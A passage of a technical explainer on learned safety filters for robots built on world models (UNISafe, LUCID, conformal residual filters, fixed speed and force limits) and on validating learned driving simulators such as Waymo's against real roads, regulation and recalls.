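To get the value in step 2, we start from the result of the proposed action, 30 cm from the door at speed 30, and brake as hard as possible. The robot moves 20 cm, then 10 cm, and stops at the door. The margins along the way are 30, 10, 0 and 0 cm, so the value is 0. A filter that checked only the next margin, 30 cm, would have allowed the action. By step 3 the robot is slow enough for the filter to let the policy continue.

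### How the filter inherits the model's errors

If the floor is wet and the robot slides 1.5 times as far as the model predicts, the filter still calculates a value of 30 cm in step 1 and allows the action. But the robot ends up 45 cm from the door instead of 60. Braking then takes it another 30 cm and then 15 cm, so it stops right at the door. The true value was therefore 0, and the filter used up the whole margin in step 1.

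Hallucinations can do more damage. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose world model was trained without recordings of cars entering a forbidden area. When the car entered the area in a prediction, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place outside. Such a prediction gives a dangerous action a high value. The fallback policy trains inside the model, so it can also learn to exploit these errors.

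### Treating doubt as a failure

Seo and colleagues therefore count high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Their method, UNISafe, replaces the margin with

$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

where $u$ is the disagreement among an ensemble of small networks, $\epsilon$ is a conformal threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $u = 3$, $\epsilon = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the margin is at most −1, even if the predicted scene looks perfectly safe. Since the value function looks ahead, the filter also avoids actions that would lead to such a state several steps later.

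The team tested the filter in a simulation where a robot arm has to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. For two policies, they compared it with an ordinary latent filter, which avoids only known failures.

| Policy | Filter | Completed | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Ordinary | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
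| Trained to imitate | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Ordinary | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The ordinary filter made the imitation policy fail more often, so adding a learned filter doesn't always help. UNISafe lowered that policy's failure rate by 29 percentage points but raised its completion rate by only 5. The other 24 points were runs in which the robot ran out of time.

Seo and colleagues then tested a real arm on the game of Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. They trained the model on 720 recordings, including 90 failures. For the test, they replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in 8% with UNISafe. The test counted only failures, so a filter that never let the arm move would have scored 0%. However, UNISafe replaced 19%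 of the actions, so it did not simply freeze the arm.

UNISafe's advantage over the ordinary filter depends on whether the recordings include failures. In a simulated driving task, the team started with 1,000 safe drives and added random ones, some of which ended in a crash. With only the safe drives, the ordinary filter distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 500 random drives added, both reached 97%.

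A filter also prevented failures that an uncertainty penalty in training did not. In the block task, a policy trained offline with such a penalty failed in 63% of attempts. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced the failure rate to 26%, though the share of completed tasks rose only from 36% to 41%.

If the fallback action is also doubtful, Seo and colleagues have the robot halt and ask for human help. Their arm carried on when they changed the colour of the target block, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. Halting suits an arm beside a wooden tower, but a drone would need a different action while it waits for help.

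### Widening the assumed error during operation

UNISafe can't react to a wet floor if all the networks in the ensemble agree on the wrong prediction. The filter by Cao and Bansal reacts instead to the residual, the gap between prediction and observation. It assumes that the next prediction could be wrong by a similar amount and looks for the worst value within that distance:

$$\bar V = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

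Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius $q$ from recent residuals, up to a fixed cap. The filter uses the cap at the start of a run, when there are no residuals yet.

In step 3 of the example, the model predicted that the proposed action would take the robot to a point 20 cm from the door, with a value of 10 cm. If recent predictions have been off by 8 cm, the robot might end up 12 cm away, with a value of 2 cm. That is below the threshold, so the filter brakes.

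*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which also adjusts the filter's caution during operation. ACoFi estimates a range of possible safety values for the proposed action and switches to the fallback policy when that range suggests danger. In two simulated environments, it led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But it measures error by checking whether the filter's successive value estimates are consistent with each other. When Cao and Bansal tested it on their simulated car, the measured error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery zone, because the estimates all came from the same wrong model and so agreed with each other.

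Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs. Including successful throws improves on the Jenga test because it shows whether a filter also spoils attempts that would have worked.

In normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter rescued many throws, but the ordinary filter and ACoFi rescued few. When the team delayed the camera images by ten frames, or two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one. Searching for the worst value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still within the 67 milliseconds between commands.

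The filter comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers the radius, not the robot's safety. It limits how often the model's error exceeds the assumed radius. With the settings from the tomato experiment, the limit for a run of $T$ steps is

$$0.20 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{T}$$

and it holds for at least 75% of runs. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, this comes to 56%. The radius could therefore be too small more than half the time without violating the guarantee. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method reacts to errors only after they appear and offers no formal guarantee of safety. The evidence for it is the experiment, not the theorem.

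### Preparing for conditions the camera cannot show

A filter that waits for a residual is too late if the first slip causes the failure. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, take the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is, and the camera may not show the oil. Their method, LUCID, gives each action the value of its worst plausible outcome:

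$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \min_d V(z'_d)\right\}$$

Here $d$ is a disturbance that changes the predicted next state. If the wheeled robot's recordings included wet floors, this filter would brake in step 1, because the worst plausible value of continuing would be 0. It would also brake in step 1 on a dry floor if it couldn't distinguish dry floors from wet ones.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as plausible. LUCID requires the altered prediction to stay close to the model's own probability distribution and to resemble states from the training data. In a test with a simulated arm that tips one block onto another, removing the resemblance requirement let the filter produce impossible accidents for every action. With the physics held constant, the arm then had almost no failures but completed no tasks.

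When they varied the weight and friction of the block, one policy completed 44% of the tasks without a filter, 45% with an ordinary filter and 73% with LUCID. Its failure rate was 54% both without a filter and with the ordinary one, and 19% with LUCID. The team also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 physical settings. With LUCID, 77 demonstrations avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 with the ordinary filter. But 34% of the replays with LUCID completed the task, compared with 33% without a filter.

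On the real robot, Seo and Bajcsy varied the spatula's friction by leaving it bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They report that using LUCID as a filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. They also used its pessimistic predictions to choose among eight movements proposed by an existing policy, which raised the success rate from 35% to 70% (from 7 to 14 successes, with 20 trials per method). The improvement is unlikely to be only luck, but the true difference could be between about 5 and 65 percentage points.

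LUCID can't account for an outcome the world model never learned, such as a spatula far more slippery than any in the recordings. It also needs a model that outputs a probability distribution for the next latent state, so it doesn't apply directly to video diffusion models. A developer could in principle combine it with the filter by Cao and Bansal, using LUCID for variation within the recordings and residuals for changes outside them.

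### What the latent state leaves out

All these filters get their information about the scene from the latent state. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. It can reject the action in both, which blocks a safe action, or accept it in both, which allows a dangerous one.

Mootz and colleagues measured this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. They added a block that was visible in the camera images but not reflected in the ball's position and speed. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's location, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It refused both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. The encoder had received images of the block, but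 the latent state had not kept that information.

They compared this filter with two others. For one, they trained the world model on safety labels as well as on prediction. For the other, they left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder only on safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
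|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner reached 72% of the goals without a filter, and the filter with the separate encoder did not lower that figure. The other two filters kept the planner from reaching most of the goals. The first row also shows a weakness of calibrating on an average. The filter met its 2% target over all dangers but accepted 15% of those caused by the block, because most of the dangers in the data came from walls.

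A larger share of refusals is unnecessary when danger is rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous. Even the best filter in the table would refuse about 160 safe actions along with those 10, so roughly 94% of its refusals would be unnecessary. The operator would have a strong reason to switch it off.

These results come from one maze and one world model. With the separate encoder, 6% of attempts ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two and 37% without a filter. A filter given the exact position of the block rejected 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder, so differences in training probably matter as well as the missing information.

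A better encoder can only keep information that the sensors provide. A hot pan can look like a cold one, and a camera can't see a finger trapped behind a box, so the robot also needs a temperature or force sensor. The training data then need correctly labeled examples of both conditions, or the network won't learn what the new reading means.

A robot can leave tasks unfinished for reasons other than the latent state. In simulated tests with a live policy, Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the model's predictions and delayed the images. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these conditions, but it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and switching to the fallback policy, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more tasks unfinished. They point out that the live policy had never learned to resume from the positions where the fallback leaves the arm. Recording demonstrations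 that start from those positions might help more than loosening the filter.

Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because the robot can try again. This is true of a robot arm working near a vase, but not of a robot that stalls while holding a door open for someone in a wheelchair. Developers should therefore report completed, failed and unfinished attempts separately, and decide in advance how many unfinished attempts are acceptable.

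### Limits that do not depend on the model

A latent filter can't be the final safeguard against injury, because its margin, its value function and usually its fallback policy are all learned. A speed limit in the motor controller doesn't depend on what the world model predicts. The controller compares each joint's measured speed with a fixed maximum and brakes or cuts the power if the joint exceeds it.

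A speed limit reduces the harm that a wrong prediction can do. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. If the moving parts have an effective mass of 8 kg, slowing from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second cuts the energy from 1 joule to 0.25 joules. A slow arm can still crush a trapped hand, so it also needs a force limit. The right force limit depends on the tool, because a knife can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper.

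These limits are too crude to replace a filter. An arm can tip over a pan of oil while moving slowly and gently, and no limit on speed or force will stop an egg from landing upside down. A strict speed limit could also make it impossible to throw a tomato into a bin. It makes sense to use fixed limits to prevent injuries and a latent filter to prevent spills, drops and breakages. If the filter makes a mistake, the robot may damage the food, but the fixed limits will still keep it from hitting anyone at full speed.

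The limits also have to be independent of the world model in practice. One crash can disable both the speed check and the model if they run on the same computer, and a dirty lens can cause errors in both the distance check and the model if they share a camera. A developer can test for this by giving the model false images, freezing its computer and commanding a movement above the speed limit, with a padded dummy in the arm's path. The arm should stay within its speed and force limits in every case, even if every prediction is wrong.

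## Simulated driving as evidence of road safety

Fixed limits on speed and force can keep a robot arm from injuring anyone, but they can't make a car harmless at 40 miles an hour. So the developer of a driverless car has to show beforehand that it will drive safely, and simulation already supplies part of the evidence.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on public roads and billions of miles in simulation (Waymo, 2026). In February 2026 it introduced a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model. Its engineers started with Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes and had been trained on a very large and varied set of videos. They trained it further to produce what the sensors on Waymo's cars would record. The sensors include cameras and lidar, which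 measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points.

According to Waymo, most companies train their simulators from scratch on their own road recordings, so the simulators learn only from situations their fleets have encountered. Waymo starts from Genie 3 instead, which lets it generate events that its fleet has never recorded. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

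In the Waymo model, engineers can change the car's driving actions, the layout of the scene (including traffic lights and other road users), or a written description of the weather and time of day. By changing the driving actions, they can test whether a car that gave way in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive break down visually when the new route strays too far from the old one, because the cameras never recorded parts of the scene. The Waymo model fills in those missing parts. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into matching camera and lidar data.

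Waymo's post contains many videos but no measurements. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The post shows that Waymo can generate these scenes, but outsiders cannot use it to judge whether a car would behave the same way in a real scene.

### Why the rarest events are the hardest to check

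A car's crash rate depends on how often it meets each kind of event and how often it then crashes:

$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the number of encounters with event $k$ per mile, and $c_k$ is the share of those encounters that end in a crash. A simulator can help estimate only $c_k$, because simulating an event such as a tornado many times doesn't show how often cars meet one on the road.

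Simulation is almost the only way to estimate $c_k$ for rare events. If a car meets a wrong-way driver once in 50 million miles, it would have to drive 50 billion miles to collect a thousand such encounters. A simulator can produce a thousand variations on demand, with different speeds, distances and light.

But the same rarity leaves developers with almost no real events to check the simulator against. A fleet with 200 million miles would have met about four wrong-way drivers. Even if the simulator predicted the outcome correctly in all four cases, it could still be wrong in up to 53% of such encounters, by the calculation behind the rule of three. For a tornado, there may be no real recording. Cars cut in front thousands of times, however, so the developer can measure the simulator's errors on those events precisely.

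Some developers fill the gap in their training data with artificial accidents. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a learned simulator from the Chinese car and phone maker. The simulator's training data include collisions and swerves from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, and hazards that a separate video generator added to driving scenes. The team checked the generator's instructions for plausible reaction times and braking distances, and removed bad videos by hand. This probably makes the model's crashes look more realistic. However, the model learned about crashes partly from other simulators, so agreement with them would be weak evidence that it is right about real crashes.

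A team can partly check a simulation of a rare event by breaking the event into parts that are easier to observe. It cannot stage a flash flood on a 40-mile-an-hour road, but it can record how lidar responds to standing water, measure how a car brakes on a wet test track, and film how drivers behave in heavy rain. This reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because a simulation can get each part right and still combine them incorrectly.

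### Checking the sensors and the car's motion

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles in the EU, lists three kinds of model that a manufacturer may validate separately: models of the sensors, the vehicle, and the environment, including other road users.

The most relevant test of simulated sensor data is whether the car's own software reacts to it as it does to real data. Suppose the software detects 95 of 100 pedestrians in real recordings made at dusk, but 99 of 100 in simulated copies of the same scenes. Even if the copies look realistic, testing on them would fail to reveal at least four of the five misses. Detection rate is one of the measures that the regulation suggests.

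Published tests more often compare the generated data with recordings directly. The Xiaomi team had its model generate depth maps, which give the distance to each point in the picture, and calculated the average relative error:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert \hat d_i - d_i\rvert}{d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the measured distance to point $i$ and $\hat d_i$ the predicted one. The result was 0.058, compared with 0.065 for the best competing model. An error of 5.8% is nearly 3 metres for a car 50 metres away.

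The same model was worse at tracking a particular object. The team gave it a description of an object and measured how well the predicted outline overlapped the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.67 at the start, 0.55 after 10 time steps, and 0.17 after 30. So a model can get the shape of a street right and still lose track of a cyclist in it. The team ran both tests on a version from an earlier stage of training than the one in its driving simulator, so the figures don't apply directly to the simulator. *HanoiWorld* (2026) notes that general image scores may not reflect whether a scene is physically plausible, so they are no better a guide for driving than for robot arms.

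A developer can check the simulated car's motion by comparing simulated and real drives that start in the same way. Luo and colleagues, who reduced the number of real drives needed by combining real and simulated results, took events such as intersections, bends and stops from road tests. They replayed the first two seconds of each recording and then let the driving policy control the simulated car for eight seconds. They compared how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and how close it was to the nearest road user at the end. The simulated and real measurements were so correlated that adding a network to correct the simulated ones brought no benefit.

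A simulated car that matches a real one on normal bends may still brake incorrectly in an emergency. At 40 miles an hour (17.9 metres per second), a car needs about 23 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 41 metres on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4. A video model may draw the wet road convincingly and still stop the car after 23 metres, particularly if most of its training videos show gentle braking. Hard braking on a wet road is easier to test than a rare accident, because a team can repeat it on a track as often as it likes.

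### Checking how other road users react

The simplest traffic simulation replays recorded cars exactly as they moved. Waymo's *Sim Agents* points out that these cars can't respond when the driverless car does something new. Suppose the new software changes lanes a second earlier than it did in the recording. A replayed car behind it will drive into it, although a real driver would have braked. But it is more dangerous if the simulated drivers always brake in time, because an aggressive lane change then looks safe however little room it leaves.

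*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public contest for traffic models that react. An entry receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 possible futures for everyone in the scene. The score depends on how well these futures cover what the recorded road users did. If the recorded driver gave way and 24 of the 32 simulated ones do too, the model has given the real outcome a probability of 75%. Even a perfect model can't get full marks, because real drivers in the same situation don't all do the same thing.

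Waymo added traffic-light violations to the score in 2025. *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a table on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, gives the best score as 78.58, for a model called SMART-R1. The top ten entries are within 0.4 points of each other, so the score no longer separates the leading models clearly. Waymo's *Challenges* says the company is not running a formal contest in 2026 but still accepts entries.

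Each recording contains only one future, in which the car drove as it did that day, so a high score can't show whether the simulated traffic would react correctly to a car that brakes later or merges more sharply. This limits the score's value for safety testing, because developers simulate those cases when they change the software. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes two additional measures for a related purpose, judging whether a traffic model is a good environment for training a driving policy.

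A newer method tests the reactions in closed loop. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) runs a driving policy in 288 difficult scenarios of six seconds each, and looks at how 1,715 other vehicles behave. It compares three quantities with the recordings: the time to a collision if nobody changes speed, the strongest acceleration or braking, and the relative speed. One of its measures is the overlap between the simulated and real distributions:

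$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of real and simulated vehicles in category $i$. The method also uses a vision-language model to check whether the vehicles' lights are in the right state, which matters because a car may slow down when it detects brake lights ahead.

A high overlap can hide differences in the behaviour that causes accidents. Suppose 10% of real drivers brake hard, 30% brake gently and 60% keep their speed, while the simulated shares are 4%, 26% and 70%. The overlap is 90%, but hard braking is less than half as common in the simulation as on the road. The developer should therefore also compare how often extreme reactions occur.

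### Comparing the whole simulator with real drives

All these parts have to work together, so the developer also needs to compare complete drives. The Xiaomi team tested six versions of its driving policy in the learned simulator and in real vehicles, looking for hazardous lane changes and late braking. The team reports that the simulator ranked the versions as the real tests did, with correlations of −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late braking.

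The paper doesn't explain the minus signs. They would make sense if one measure counted faults and the other was a score where higher is better. The correlations are imprecise because there were only six versions. Without the minus signs, their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98. The faults were also common enough to count in road tests, so we can learn little from the result about rarer events such as wrong-way drivers or floods.

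*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared ways of predicting driving performance in simulation and in two real-world settings, and concluded that results in simulation don't always indicate results on the road.

### What approval requires of a simulator

In the EU, a manufacturer needs official approval before it can sell a driverless vehicle, and it may use simulation as part of its evidence. The 2022 regulation requires a credibility assessment of the whole toolchain, meaning the simulation programs and models together. As in ASME's V&V 40, the scrutiny a model needs depends on its risk.

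The manufacturer has to define what the simulator is for, list its assumptions and limits, and justify the difference it will tolerate between simulated and real results. It then has to show that the simulator stays within this tolerance in scenarios that cover as many of the operating conditions as possible. It also has to estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed. For models that involve chance, it must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. The manufacturer documents all this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which may carry out its own physical tests. This process establishes the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence.

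The regulation's principles for simulation don't mention learned models, but they apply to any simulation model, including a learned one. Some are straightforward to meet. For example, an engineer can repeat a run exactly by storing the model's version, its inputs and its random numbers. Others fit learned models badly, such as the expectation that manufacturers calibrate a model's parameters and find the most critical ones. This makes sense for a friction coefficient but hardly for one of a billion network weights. A manufacturer could instead vary the inputs, such as the speed of the car ahead, and measure how much the outcome changes.

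The hardest requirement for a learned simulator to meet is that the test scenarios be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" outside the range of the validation. There is some reason to expect this of a simulator that uses written physics, because the same equations apply at 50 and at 55 miles an hour, but a neural network offers no such assurance.

The rules also don't explicitly require a list of the videos that a network learned from, though they do require a record of the data that the manufacturer used to validate the simulator. If the toolchain relies on another organisation's product, the manufacturer has to explain why it trusts that product's quality. This would apply to a company that built its simulator on someone else's general video model.

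*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulation unchanged. It made automated valet parking, at up to 30 km/h, the first use exempt from the usual limit of 1,500 vehicles of one type per year.

The United Nations adopted its own rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and a separate global technical regulation also suits countries without such approval. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road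 than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a late addition to the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The wording covers learned simulators without naming them. More specific rules may follow, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027. UN members are discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, but they haven't settled how to grade credibility or how large the safety margins should be. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

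The United States has no such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and seek recalls afterwards. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft of the UN's global technical regulation to help form the US position and consider how the regulation might relate to future US rules. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft gives significant weight to the credibility of testing and combines simulation with track and road tests. For now, incident reports and recalls are the main public sources on how driverless cars behave in conditions that their developers handled badly or didn't expect.

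### What happened on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (ABC7 News, 2026) quotes the recall documents as saying that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross.

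Two months earlier, Waymo had published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. The recall documents describe how the car responded to water it had detected, so they concern its driving decisions and don't show that the simulator failed. The case does show that simulated floods count as evidence only if they include fast roads as well as quiet streets, and only if the test has a correct rule for passing. A car that slows down and then drives into deep water would pass a test that only required it to slow down.

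In an earlier recall, in December 2025, Waymo reported that some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one of them a student was still in the road. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this fault. A developer can avoid that by letting each simulated encounter run until the bus has left.

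IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's cars halted in traffic during power cuts in San Francisco that same month, causing gridlock. Stopping at a dead traffic light may be reasonable for a single car, but many cars stopping at once block the streets, and simulating one driverless car at a time can't reveal this. The article also reports an investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but it doesn't connect that collision with any simulator.

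### New cities, seasons and software versions

Waymo first responded to the flood by restricting where and when its cars drive. NHTSA (2026) reports that from 20 April the company used weather controls and map changes to avoid conditions in which fast roads were more likely to be flooded, while it developed a final remedy. This is a sensible way to deal with missing evidence, because a car doesn't need to handle floods it never encounters. If Waymo later lifts the restrictions, it will need evidence that its cars can drive safely in the conditions it had excluded.

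Moving to a new city can change the crash rate even if the car and the simulator stay the same. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts that a car gets into trouble in one of ten encounters with a flooded road. In a dry city with one such encounter per million miles, the car gets into trouble once every 10 million miles. In a city with 20 encounters per million miles, it gets into trouble once every 500,000 miles. The developer can correct for this by using the new city's encounter rate, $\lambda_k$. The correction fails if the chance of trouble in each encounter, $c_k$, has changed as well, for instance because local drivers leave smaller gaps or the water hides deeper dips in the road.

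The table shows which evidence each kind of change is most likely to undermine.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New city | How often events occur and how people drive | The traffic model, against local recordings |
| New season | Grip, visibility and sensor readings | Braking and detection in rain, snow or low sun |
| New driving software | How the car moves and how others react to it | Complete drives, simulated and real |
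| New version of the world model | Every simulated result | The paired comparisons with real drives |

New driving software is the most common of these changes and the easiest to underestimate, because a version that merges more assertively creates situations that the earlier recordings don't contain. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to store every simulator version used to produce approval data and to trace results to the version that produced them. It also lets them reuse results from an earlier assessment. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the old results still apply, such as a small set of new drives in which the simulator predicts the new software's behaviour as accurately as it predicted the old software's.

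A developer can run a similar check before opening a service in a new city. If the simulator predicts four hard stops per 1,000 miles there, the car should make about 20 over 5,000 miles with a safety driver. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 30, so 40 would be a clear sign that the simulator doesn't represent the new city well. A result near 20 would support using the simulator for everyday traffic there, but 5,000 miles are far too few to test its predictions for floods or wrong-way drivers.
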